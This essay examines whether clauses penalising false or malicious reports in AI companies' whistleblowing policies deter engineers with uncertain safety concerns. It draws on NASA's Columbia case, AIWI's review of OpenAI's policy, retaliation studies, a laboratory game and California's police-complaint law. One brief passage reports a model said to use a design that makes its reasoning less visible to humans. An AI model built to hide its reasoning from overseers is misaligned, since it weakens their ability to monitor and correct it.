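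The engineers' own opinions also shifted. They finished an analysis that did not show a danger to the flight, though they stressed how uncertain it was. After talking to the people who had done the work, Rocha felt more comfortable and wrote to his managers that there was no safety issue. His colleagues agreed but still wanted pictures. In effect, they were worried about a danger they considered unlikely and had an easy way to check for it. On 1 February, Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

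Getting pictures would have caused little disruption, though the crew would have had to turn the shuttle and interrupt some experiments. Ham reportedly said that even if they saw damage, they could do nothing about it. NASA's later study for the board found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had known about catastrophic damage before the seventh day of the flight. It may already have been too late when Rocha wrote his unsent e-mail on the seventh day, but the first request for pictures had come on the second day.

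The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had required engineers to produce evidence that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. NASA has since adopted a formal procedure for dissent.

People remember these two cases because they ended in disaster. Engineers presumably raised other worries before flights that landed safely, and NASA could not have cancelled a launch for each one. Thiokol's engineers wanted a launch delayed, and a manager can reasonably want strong evidence before agreeing to that. The same standard is much harder to justify for a request to take a photograph. Hanna's request for more tests is more like the photograph request, although with a launch date a week away, it could amount to a request for a delay.

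### Policies that already protect honest mistakes

Defenders of the existing rules reply that if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their promises to people who make reasonable mistakes, q is zero for any engineer with a reasonable belief and no malicious intent. Also, no public example exists of an AI company using a misuse clause to punish someone for an honest but mistaken safety report.

This is a good reply to the claim that the rules allow companies to punish every mistake. It is less convincing as a prediction of what Hanna will do, because the q in her calculation is her own guess. She can believe that the company is probably fair and still allow a 5% chance that it will misjudge her. At that level, the company would not hear any concern that its engineers considered less than 20% likely. She also can't learn much from the lack of known punishments, because she might not hear about them, and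 a clause that deters people effectively may never need to be used.

The protection is also least certain for the people who need it most. Someone with strong evidence can easily show that her belief was reasonable. Omar has a 5% suspicion and very little evidence to support it. OpenAI's definition may well cover him, but he would have to read it closely enough to notice, and then trust a reviewer to read it the same way.

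Even so, neither Detert and Edmondson's surveys nor the NASA investigations can show that a misuse clause makes this uncertainty worse. Engineers might be just as quiet at a company with no such clause, and only a comparison of different rules could settle that. A clear definition of good faith might also reassure people who would otherwise imagine a harsher rule.

Most critics would not abolish the conditions. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reporters regardless of their motives, but they would keep a good-faith requirement for internal channels. A company could similarly punish only people it can show knew their reports were false. If it already intends not to punish Hanna and Omar, it would give up very little by telling them so.

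## The case that retaliation and inaction deter more than wording

People who hold the third view doubt that a better definition of good faith would change what Hanna does. They expect her to ask what happened to the last person who spoke up, and whether anyone acted on the report. She may never have opened the policy, but she will have heard if a colleague questioned a launch in the spring and by summer his managers had moved him to a duller team and released the model unchanged.

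### What insiders know about their channels

When AIWI, a whistleblower charity, began a campaign in 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, it reported that many of the current and former insiders it had interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channel, rather than dismissal. AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed, so the proportion is unknown, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues.

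Engineers' discomfort about asking Compliance for a copy of the reporting policy makes sense, because asking more or less reveals that they are thinking of using it.

If few people read the policy, its wording can't directly frighten or reassure many people. Those who are close to reporting are probably more likely to read it. AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern, and a lawyer will read the policy closely. So Hanna may not see the wording until she has already half decided what to do.

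AIWI also tells insiders to consider whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem, and whether the report suits the company's commercial aims. The finance clerk's report of a forged hotel invoice does well on both counts, because executives don't want to pay false bills, but Hanna's report threatens a launch date.

### AIWI's criticisms of OpenAI's channel

AIWI worked with a group of lawyers and scholars to evaluate OpenAI's 2024 policy, and found problems it thought likely to deter well-informed insiders. The table compares AIWI's main criticisms with the 2026 revision.

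| Criticism of the 2024 policy | Position after the 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| The Legal team, whose duty is to the company, controls the channel | Partly answered: Compliance now coordinates reports, but its independence from Legal, human resources and executives is unclear |
| Employees may be unable to enforce the promise against retaliation | Not answered |
| Reporters who disagree with an outcome have no route of appeal | Not answered |
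| Reporters have no assurance of hearing back | Largely answered, with deadlines for acknowledgement and a first update |
| Staff cannot tell what triggers an independent investigation | Partly answered by the separate category for AI safety |
| Staff cannot tell who may learn a reporter's identity | Consent rules appear only in the appendix for the European Union |
| OpenAI publishes nothing on how well the system works | Not answered |

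AIWI made 13 recommendations and considered 5 of them critical. By AIWI's count, OpenAI wholly or partly met 8, including 3 of the critical ones. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the criticisms, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

The 2026 policy also omits some commitments that California's SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation and a separate process for reports about senior leaders. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do these things in practice. The monthly updates matter here because a reporter who hears nothing after the first month may well tell her friends that nothing happened.

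Hardly any of these criticisms concern the definition of good faith. AIWI worries much more about who handles a report and what a reporter can do if the company breaks its promise. This is informed opinion based on the document and published standards, and AIWI did not measure what deters people. Several of the missing protections would also need new wording, such as a contract clause that makes the company's promise enforceable.

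### Where the figure of 90% comes from

AIWI warns insiders that more than nine in ten retaliation cases brought against companies under federal law involve people who reported internally. The figure comes from a working paper whose findings Kohn, Petit and colleagues summarise in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*. They collected reported decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, which protect people who report securities violations. In 102 cases the record made clear how the employee had reported. Of these employees, 91% had reported only inside the company, 5% only to the government, and 4% to both. Nineteen cases included a ruling that the employer had retaliated illegally, and in 18 of them the employee had reported only internally.

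Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters face higher *rates* of retaliation, but their data can't show that because they did not count the people who reported and suffered no retaliation. The table below uses a hypothetical 100 retaliation cases among 10,000 people who reported. The cases are divided as in the study, with 91 internal and 9 involving the government.

| People who reported only internally | People who went to the government | Retaliation rate, internal only | Retaliation rate, government |
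|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 9,100 | 900 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 9,500 | 500 | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The same cases could mean that internal reporting is twice as dangerous as reporting to the government, or about half as dangerous. Most insiders try an internal route first, so any of these rows could be close to the truth.

The cases are also unusual because each employee had to recognise the retaliation, find a lawyer and pursue the claim to a published decision. People whose managers merely stopped inviting them to meetings are unlikely to appear, though AIWI's interviewee expected that kind of treatment. Still, Kohn and colleagues plausibly suggest that internal reporting could be riskier because people can report to the government anonymously.

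Kohn is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and his co-authors worked there, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024). He also chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes advising insiders generally to avoid internal channels. An engineer who finds both warnings on AIWI's page may not realise that Kohn is connected to both.

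*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* describes a different group, employees who sued firms under the False Claims Act for defrauding the government. In more than a third of cases, the employee reported being fired. The employees said that firms typically ignored the issue and that only 6% opened an internal investigation. Employees whose firms investigated promptly and fixed the problem had much less reason to sue, so these numbers support the third view less strongly than they would if they covered everyone who reports.

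AIWI's collection of cases from AI and large technology companies has a similar limitation, because a concern that a manager fixed within days would never have reached it. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which six involve named people. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and AIWI found some change at the company afterwards in each case. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. An engineer might conclude from these stories, without good evidence, that companies respond only to publicity.

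### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about Astra, a model said to use a design that makes its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

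#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said it had also found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

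OpenAI denied retaliation. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas, and said it agreed with their recommendations on outside auditors and on keeping models open to monitoring. It did not publicly identify the further breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

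#### The researchers' account

Korbak was the technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two independent safety organisations, into the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. METR declined to comment. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the firings "pretextual". ABC News reported that the researchers' letter also said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

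Wang wrote that the reason she heard for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. According to the open letter, as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she had clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive. The three also denied being the source of the article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

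They warned in their letter that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* also quotes the letter as saying that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". Wang wrote that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

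#### What a colleague could infer

OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers over their handling of information. It did not accuse them of making a false or malicious report, so the dismissals are not evidence of how it applies a misuse clause. Even by the researchers' own account, they got into trouble for speaking out and for contact with outsiders, not for a report to Compliance. The case could still add to Hanna's fear, because she may not draw these distinctions when she wonders whether to become known as a critic of the launch.

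She also has no way to check either story. A company with good reasons for a dismissal may be unable to publish them without exposing the person or the secret involved, but its silence then looks much like that of a company with bad reasons. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, and thinks OpenAI must persuade its staff that safety advocacy had nothing to do with the decision. Former employees quoted there were sceptical, while current employees had made no public comment, which could reflect fear, loyalty or a lawyer's advice.

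Some colleagues will remember that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two contested dismissals in two and a half years may be enough to make a cautious engineer expect retaliation, though they don't prove a pattern of it.

### Studies of fear and inaction

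Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied large increases in American unemployment benefits to separate the fear of losing a job from other reasons people keep quiet, something anecdotes and court cases can't do. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly for the worker but don't change an employer's rules on good faith or misuse. After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator.

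The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the added complaints probably had merit, though more complaints may have led to more inspections, which could find violations even where the original complaint was weak. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that the effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, as one would expect if fear of retaliation had kept people quiet before.

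*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* suggests that workers hold back complaints that are less likely to be upheld when losing their job would cost them more. After North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by half, the share of sexual harassment charges that the responsible federal agency judged to have merit rose by more than 30%.

Fear can deter sound complaints even when, as a defender of strict rules could say, it improves the average complaint. Suppose workers file 100 charges and the agency upholds 30. If fear reduces these to 60 charges, of which the agency upholds 24, the share upheld rises from 30% to 40%, but workers no longer file six sound charges and 34 others. If fear had the same effect inside an AI company, the lost reports would mostly resemble those of Hanna and Omar, who cannot easily prove what they suspect.

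*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) provides evidence on inaction. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, issued press releases about violations when the penalty exceeded a set amount. Heese and Leonelli compared counties where OSHA had publicised a violation with others in the same state where the penalty fell below the cutoff. In the six months after a press release, tips about other facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%, or roughly 400 extra tips across the 554 press releases studied.

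The effect was stronger when a whistleblower had prompted the case OSHA publicised, which suggests that people are more willing to report when they see that an earlier report led to action. Inspections then rose by about 14%, and violations and penalties by 21%, so the extra tips do not seem to have been mostly unfounded.

The increase came mostly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, so some workers may just have learned that the programme existed. It was also concentrated in states with high union membership, where workers have more help against retaliation. Proof that somebody acts on reports may therefore do little to encourage reports from workers who still expect to lose their jobs. The effect also faded after about six months, so a company that publicised one good outcome could not rely on it for long.

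Heese and Leonelli also cite a survey in which 39% of employees who had experienced misconduct lacked confidence that anyone would address it fairly or take it seriously. In another they cite, of almost 4,000 employees, 59% thought their identity would become known even if they reported anonymously.

All this research concerns government regulators, and workplace hazards or harassment that people had usually seen firsthand. Unemployment benefits would also do little to reassure a highly paid engineer. The closest equivalent for her might be a guarantee that she would keep her unvested equity if she lost her job after reporting. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that workplace injuries fell substantially in states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. That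 supports AIWI's concern with enforceable rights, although the study covers both protections together.

### Retaliation in the model of Hanna's decision

The earlier model of Hanna's decision counted only the risk of reporting and being wrong. Retaliation can also reach people who are right. Let r be the chance that managers retaliate whether or not her concern is true, and suppose that this would cost her the same amount, L, as being treated as an abuser of the channel. The lowest probability at which she reports becomes

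p > ((q + r)·L + c) / (a·B + q·L)

The other letters mean the same as before. The table again uses B = 100 (what action on a true report is worth to her), L = 200 and c = 2 (the effort of reporting).

| Mistaken report counts as misuse (q) | Retaliation in any case (r) | Company acts on a true report (a) | Lowest probability worth reporting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 37% |
| 0% | 5% | 50% | 24% |
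| 5% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 4% |
| 0% | 5% | 10% | Nobody reports |

Hanna, at 33%, stays silent in the first row. Removing either risk is enough to make her report, so the misuse clause still matters here. Omar, with his 5% suspicion, reports only when both risks are gone. In the last row, the company has no misuse clause but acts on only one true report in ten. Even an engineer who was certain of her facts would expect to gain 10 points and lose 12, so no change to the definition of good faith could persuade her to report.

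These numbers are also invented, with the two risks set equal by assumption. The third view is right only if engineers believe r is much larger than q, and nobody has published a survey asking them about both.

### A vague clause as a pretext

People who want to loosen the rules reply, with good reason, that the two risks are hard to separate. A manager who wants to get rid of Hanna needs a reason that human resources will accept. If the policy penalises "misleading" reports or "malicious intent", he can find one in her report or in her bad-tempered messages about the launch, without waiting for her to miss a deadline. On this argument, a vague clause makes retaliation easier and lets the company describe it as discipline.

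Proponents of the third view reply that managers can cite plenty of other reasons. Most American employees work at will, and a determined manager can point to poor performance, a reorganisation or a breach of the rules on data. If the OpenAI researchers are right about their dismissals, the company used rules about information as its pretext and did not need a misuse clause. Deleting the clause from the reporting policy would have left those rules in place.

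Still, a manager who has to find another reason may have more trouble defending it. Under SB 53, for example, the company would have to prove reasons independent of Hanna's report, and a complaint about the report's tone would hardly qualify. A narrow misuse clause therefore gives her some protection against a hostile manager, though much less than a company that did not tolerate him would.

The fired researchers evidently think wording matters as well. Their letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

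## What experiments and changes of rule show about deterrence

To test whether a rule deters reporting, researchers need to change only that rule and know which reports are true. Companies can rarely do this, because they don't see the reports that people decided against making and cannot confirm many of those they receive. Laboratory experiments can avoid both problems, but the participants are usually students with only a few euros at stake.

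In the most relevant experiment, requiring proof prevented many lies and hardly any true reports. But the potential reporters knew the facts, so the experiment is a much weaker guide to how Hanna would respond, since she has only a suspicion and forty pairs of prompts.

### A game about misconduct

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports a game played by about 650 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. Each session had 30 rounds, with players joining new groups of four in each.

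The employer first chose whether to break a rule protecting a third party, who made no decisions and lost points if she broke it. The employee could then ask a prosecutor to investigate, whether or not the employer had broken the rule. The prosecutor saw the request but didn't know if it was justified, and an investigation always revealed the truth. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee unless he had protection.

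An employee earned 40 points, worth about €2.70, if he kept his job and nothing if he lost it. The employer gained 50 points by breaking the rule but paid a fine of 60 if the prosecutor found out. The third party lost 70 points from an undetected violation and 50 from a detected one. The prosecutor did best by investigating only guilty employers:

| | Employer broke the rule | Employer did not |
|---|---:|---:|
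| Prosecutor investigates | −10 | −20 |
| Prosecutor does nothing | −20 | 0 |

Each employee was equally likely to be a productive worker, who earned the employer 80 points, or a weak one, who earned 30. A replacement earned 70. Employers therefore gained by dismissing a weak worker whatever he did, and a weak worker could gain by reporting an innocent employer if the report protected his job.

Mechtenberg and colleagues varied the conditions for protecting an employee who reported his employer. In the first version, nothing protected him. In the second, sending a report was enough, which they treat as a stand-in for laws that protect any reasonable belief. The third also required the prosecutor to investigate, and the fourth required the investigation to confirm a violation. *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an earlier draft by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), calls the second version's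 standard "belief-based" and the fourth's "fact-based". Employees chose what they would do if the employer was guilty and if he was innocent, so the researchers could count lies as well as true reports.

| What the employee needed for protection | Reported a guilty employer (weak / productive workers) | Reported an innocent employer (weak / productive workers) | Share of reports that were true | Prosecutor investigated after a report |
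|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection available | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 71% | 93% |
| A report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 58% | 65% |
| A report and an investigation | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 54% | 79% |
| A report, an investigation and proof | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 76% | 79% |

The last two versions differ only in the demand for proof, so comparing them best isolates its effect. When proof was required, true reports hardly changed, but false reports fell from 72% to 19% among weak workers and from 27% to 5% among productive ones. Compared with the most lenient version, where a report alone was enough, false reports were 33 to 62 percentage points lower when proof was required. True reports were 5 to 9 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

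This is good evidence that people will abuse a channel if they have something to gain and nothing to lose. Even productive workers, whom employers almost never dismissed if they kept quiet, often lied when making a report was enough to protect them. Of the 44 people who played a productive worker with an innocent employer in that version, 16 never sent a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more averse to risk on average, so they may have been protecting themselves from a very unlikely dismissal. In another version, employers lost 10 points whenever they were investigated, even if they were innocent, and employees lied about as often as before.

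Few AI engineers have this motive as strongly as the weak workers did. The game also left out the lawyers, awkward meetings and damaged reputations that can follow a false report, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports outside the laboratory.

#### The larger effect of dismissal

In another pair of versions, a replacement was no more productive than a weak worker, so employers gained nothing by dismissing weak workers. Without protection, employers still dismissed 77% of the weak workers who reported, compared with 18% of those who kept quiet. Productive workers also risked their jobs by reporting. Only 48% of weak workers and 52% of productive ones reported a guilty employer.

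When a report was enough to protect them, those shares rose to 95% and 92%. False reports also rose, from about 5% to 61% among weak workers and 48% among productive ones.

Protection from dismissal therefore raised true reports by at least 40 points, while the demand for proof reduced them by at most 9. This suggests that retaliation deters people more than the wording of the rules does, at least among people who know they are right. The result is also consistent with the study of unemployment benefits, in which workers complained more when losing a job would hurt them less.

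### Whether prosecutors believed the reports

Defenders of misuse rules also argue that false reports make managers take true ones less seriously. The game's results give this argument some support. Prosecutors investigated 93% of reports when employees had no protection, but only 65% when making a report was enough to protect them. Although more employees reported guilty employers when any report brought protection, 38% of violations went undetected, compared with 29% without protection.

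A prosecutor who cared only about his own points had good reason to be selective. If m is the chance that a report is true, he expects to lose 10m + 20(1 − m) by investigating and 20m by doing nothing. He should investigate when

m > 2/3

Reports were reliable enough to pass this test when employees had no protection (71% were true) and when protection required proof (76%), but not in the two versions in between.

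Prosecutors, however, investigated 79% of reports both when 54% were true and when 76% were, so removing most of the lies did not make true reports more likely to be investigated. Prosecutors were also more willing to act on reports from unprotected employees than on the more reliable reports sent under the demand for proof. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may undervalue reports from protected employees. Perhaps an employee who risks his job seems more believable.

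The 2017 draft treated the results as a stronger case for strict rules than the 2020 paper does. It compared the version that demanded proof with the one in which a report alone gave protection, and attributed the rise in investigations from 65% to 79% to the fall in false reports. But those versions differ in two ways, and requiring an investigation, without demanding proof, was enough to raise the rate to 79%. The 2020 paper relies on the narrower comparison and concludes that false reports cannot fully explain the prosecutors' reluctance. It also states that the strictest version is not a policy recommendation. Citing only the draft therefore overstates the experiment's support for strict rules.

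How this applies to a safety concern also depends on the payoffs. Even a prosecutor who cared as much about the third party as about himself would investigate only if the chance of a violation was above 40%, because detection saved the third party just 20 points. He would turn Hanna away if the chance was one in three. If detection saved the third party 200 points, he should investigate whenever the chance was above about 9%.

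### What changes when the reporter is unsure

Every employee in the game knew whether the employer was guilty when deciding what to report. No one could make an honest mistake, as an engineer might by misreading a server log or running too few prompts, so every false report was a lie. Investigations were also perfect in the main versions, so a rule against lying and a rule demanding proof would have caught the same people.

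Outside the game, the two rules treat an honest mistake very differently. To show how much this could matter, the table gives the chance of dismissal for an employee who knows the employer is guilty, for Hanna, who sees a one-in-three chance of guilt, and for Omar, who sees a 5% chance. It assumes that the prosecutor always investigates and that the employer dismisses 30% of productive workers who report without protection, as happened in the version of the game where nobody had protection.

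| Reporter | A report is enough | Proof required, perfect investigations | Proof required, investigations miss 30% of violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certain | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Hanna | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Omar | 0% | 29% | 29% |

When investigations are perfect, requiring proof adds no risk for someone who is certain, but it raises Hanna's risk from zero to 20%. The employees Mechtenberg and colleagues studied are in the first row, and unsurprisingly, few of them fell silent.

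The 2017 draft tested unreliable investigations in a version where the prosecutor missed 30% of violations. In that version, 86% of weak workers and 76% of productive ones still reported a guilty employer, compared with 92% and 80% when investigations were perfect. The difference was not statistically significant. Honest people were apparently willing to accept some risk that an investigation would fail to support them, which is useful evidence for defenders of strict rules. But an engineer has far more to lose than these workers, whose dismissal would have cost them less than three euros, and only if the experimenters picked that round for payment.

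The game's proof requirement is also stricter than the published rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which protect reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong. No version of the game punished employees for lying, so it tested the loss of protection but not the threat of discipline that many misuse clauses add.

Employees in the game learned the outcome within minutes, but proving a report right can take years in practice. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention *Heinisch v. Germany*, in which an employer dismissed a geriatric nurse after she truthfully reported misconduct. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights upheld her protection. A rule that protects reporters only once they are proven right can therefore leave even a correct reporter without a job for a long time.

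### When a promise of protection frightens people

Wording that a company intends as reassurance can also discourage people from reporting. The American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests* describes a test of this by James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault on 68 graduate students in an auditing course, who had on average about a year's experience as auditors. The students read about an accountant who found evidence that the partner supervising an audit had clearly broken professional rules, then rated from 1 to 9 how likely the accountant was to use the firm's hotline.

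Half the students read that the hotline existed to report improper conduct and that responses were anonymous. The others read the same text followed by a promise that reporters would not suffer retaliation, with examples such as threats, harassment and loss of job or promotion. The average likelihood was 5.97 without the promise and 5.09 with it, a drop of about a ninth of the scale's range.

Wainberg and Perreault think the list made readers picture the things it prohibited. "All the protections are really a list of the things that can go wrong," Wainberg says in *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016). Students also rated whether reporting would damage the accountant's chances of promotion, and the two groups averaged 4.97 and 6.18. The Association gives the higher average for students who read no promise, which contradicts its statement that the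 promise raised perceived risk by about 25%. Hellegaard also says perceived risk rose, so the Association probably swapped the two averages.

The longer text also differed by telling people who suffered retaliation to go to their direct supervisor or to human resources. Because the story was about a misbehaving boss, some readers may have found that advice more worrying than the list. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the list.

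In *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing*, Shipman (2015) describes research from North Carolina State and Bucknell universities in which strong, reliable policies against retaliation encouraged people to report internally. Wilson, in the doctoral dissertation *The Effect of the Dodd-Frank Act on Corporate Whistleblowing*, found that stronger protection increased the perceived cost of reporting but had no main effect on people's intention to report.

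These results are compatible if the strength of a protection and the way a company describes it affect people separately. An engineer could be glad that her contract protects her unvested equity and still feel uneasy after reading a long list of ways managers might punish her. Wainberg and Perreault suggest that companies leave out the vivid detail and publicise cases in which employees reported successfully, but they do not advise dropping the statement that retaliation is forbidden.

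The experiment shows that a few sentences can change how people judge the risk of reporting. If a promise not to punish people can frighten them, a misuse clause that threatens to discipline false reporters could do so too. But Wainberg and Perreault did not test such a threat, and its effect might be much larger or smaller. Their students were also predicting what somebody else would do about a clear violation, whereas Hanna would be deciding for herself, with much weaker evidence.

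### Waiting for better evidence

People may hold back concerns when their evidence is weak, even if no rule requires them to. CPA Canada, the national body for Canadian accountants, cites a poll in which over 90% of workers said they would have felt more comfortable flagging suspicious activity if they had had more evidence. Almost half said legal protections in the United States and the United Kingdom were too weak for them to feel comfortable coming forward.

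Nearly anyone would be more comfortable speaking up with better evidence, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds. It does not measure how many people stayed silent because they lacked such evidence. Still, it fits Detert and Edmondson's finding that people at work believe they need solid data before speaking up.

Weak evidence may also remove the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when others know about the same problem. Brink, Eller and Gan (2015), in *Reporting Fraud*, did not find the effect when evidence of fraud was weak. Their analysis suggests that the effect arises because people feel less personally responsible for reporting.

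Hanna's colleague has read her customer prompts and knows about her suspicion. On this evidence, his knowledge may not make her less likely to report. A less encouraging explanation for the result is that very few people would report weak evidence even when they alone knew about it, so the presence of others could not reduce the number much further.

### California's warning to people who complain about the police

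For about thirty years, California law warned people against false complaints much more directly than a company policy does. In 1995, the state made it a misdemeanour to knowingly file a false complaint of police misconduct, according to AALRR's *California Supreme Court Strikes Down Penal Code §148.6(a)(2) as Unconstitutional* (2025). It also required complainants to sign a warning. Police agencies had to obtain the signature before accepting a complaint, according to FindLaw's *Los Angeles Police Protective League v. City of Los Angeles*.

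The form told people they had a right to complain even if there was not enough evidence to warrant action, according to LCW's *Los Angeles Police Protective League v. City of Los Angeles*. It then warned in capital letters that anyone who knowingly made a false complaint could be prosecuted. The California Department of Justice's *Changes in the Law Regarding California Penal Code Section 148.6* (2026) reproduces the wording, which ended with a line for complainants to confirm they had read and understood it.

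A careful reader with an honest suspicion had nothing to fear from this text. People disagreed about whether it would frighten honest people anyway, and the dispute over misuse clauses is about the same question.

#### The courts disagree

The California Supreme Court upheld the law in 2002, in *People v. Stanistreet*. Federal courts disagreed, according to Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Strikes Down Penal Code Section 148.6 Provisions Penalizing False*. One struck down a similar Nevada law, also in 2002, and a federal appeals court ruled against the California law in 2005, in *Chaker v. Crogan*.

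Los Angeles did not require people to sign the warning. A federal consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, prohibited the city from requiring signatures until 2013, and the city chose not to require them after that. The police officers' union sued to make the city use the form. The union argued that the warning was necessary to prevent false complaints that could hold up an officer's career, according to The Daily BS's *Warning on LAPD complaints can deter truthful claims, California Supreme Court rules* (2025).

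The union won in the appeal court but lost 6–1 in the California Supreme Court on 10 November 2025. Justice Joshua Groban wrote for the majority that the provisions "threaten censorship of ideas" by deterring truthful or well-intentioned complaints (Daily Journal, *State Supreme Court strikes down law punishing false police misconduct complaints*, 2025). The court struck down both the crime and the warning, but did not formally overrule its 2002 decision, according to Ettinger's *6-1 Supreme Court strikes down statute that could inhibit complaints against police* (2025).

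The majority also called the crime "ill-defined" and "asymmetrical". The law punished people who lied in a complaint against an officer, but not people who lied in the officer's defence. A company's rules can be asymmetrical in the same way if it threatens to discipline an engineer for a false report but has no matching penalty for a manager who misleads the reviewers.

Justice Goodwin Liu dissented because he thought the law and its warning were no more unconstitutional than laws against perjury or false police reports. His comparison has some force, since the SEC takes whistleblower tips under penalty of perjury and still receives thousands a year. But those whistleblowers may be hoping for a large award, and someone complaining about a rude or violent officer has no such incentive.

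#### How far the comparison goes

The First Amendment restricts governments, so the ruling does not stop a private company from disciplining employees for false reports. The majority also did not estimate how many people the warning deterred from filing complaints. It could decide that the law threatened too much honest speech without such an estimate.

California's warning was probably more likely to deter people than most misuse clauses are, because complainants had to read and sign it just before they filed. A misuse clause at Hanna's company might have a more similar effect if it appeared on the reporting form and she had to tick a box. Complainants also risked a criminal conviction, whereas Hanna risks her job, her equity and her standing among people she sees every day. It is hard to say which would frighten an honest but unsure person more.

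Now that the law has ended, researchers could estimate the warning's effect by comparing police agencies that stopped using it after November 2025 with Los Angeles, which had already gone without it for years. If, for example, complaints rose by 12% at those agencies and by 4% in Los Angeles, the 8-point difference would be a rough estimate of the effect, provided complaints would otherwise have followed similar trends. If agencies also upheld more complaints than before, some of the people who had stayed silent must have had good cause to complain. If the number upheld stayed the same, the added complaints might be mostly unfounded, or true but hard to prove.

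### Testing a misuse clause directly

Neither the Hamburg experiment nor Wainberg and Perreault's included a misuse clause from a company policy. A company that deleted its clause and counted reports would struggle to interpret the result. If it normally receives 66 reports a year, chance could easily move the total by 16 in either direction. Safety concerns would be only a fraction of the total, and managers who deleted the clause might start treating reporters better in other ways too.

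A controlled test could show engineers the same set of results, such as Hanna's forty pairs, with different versions of a reporting policy. One version might have no misuse clause, and another might threaten discipline for "false or malicious" reports. If half of engineers would report without the clause, researchers would need about 390 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 40%. With 34 people per version, the number in Wainberg and Perreault's study, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 34 percentage points or more in a yes-or-no answer.

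Researchers would also need to include a case with strong evidence, such as the finance clerk's forged invoice. People who want looser rules predict that a clause will silence Hanna more than the clerk. To detect a ten-point difference between those two effects, researchers would need about 3,100 respondents. That is probably too many to recruit from AI safety teams alone, so they might have to include engineers from other industries.

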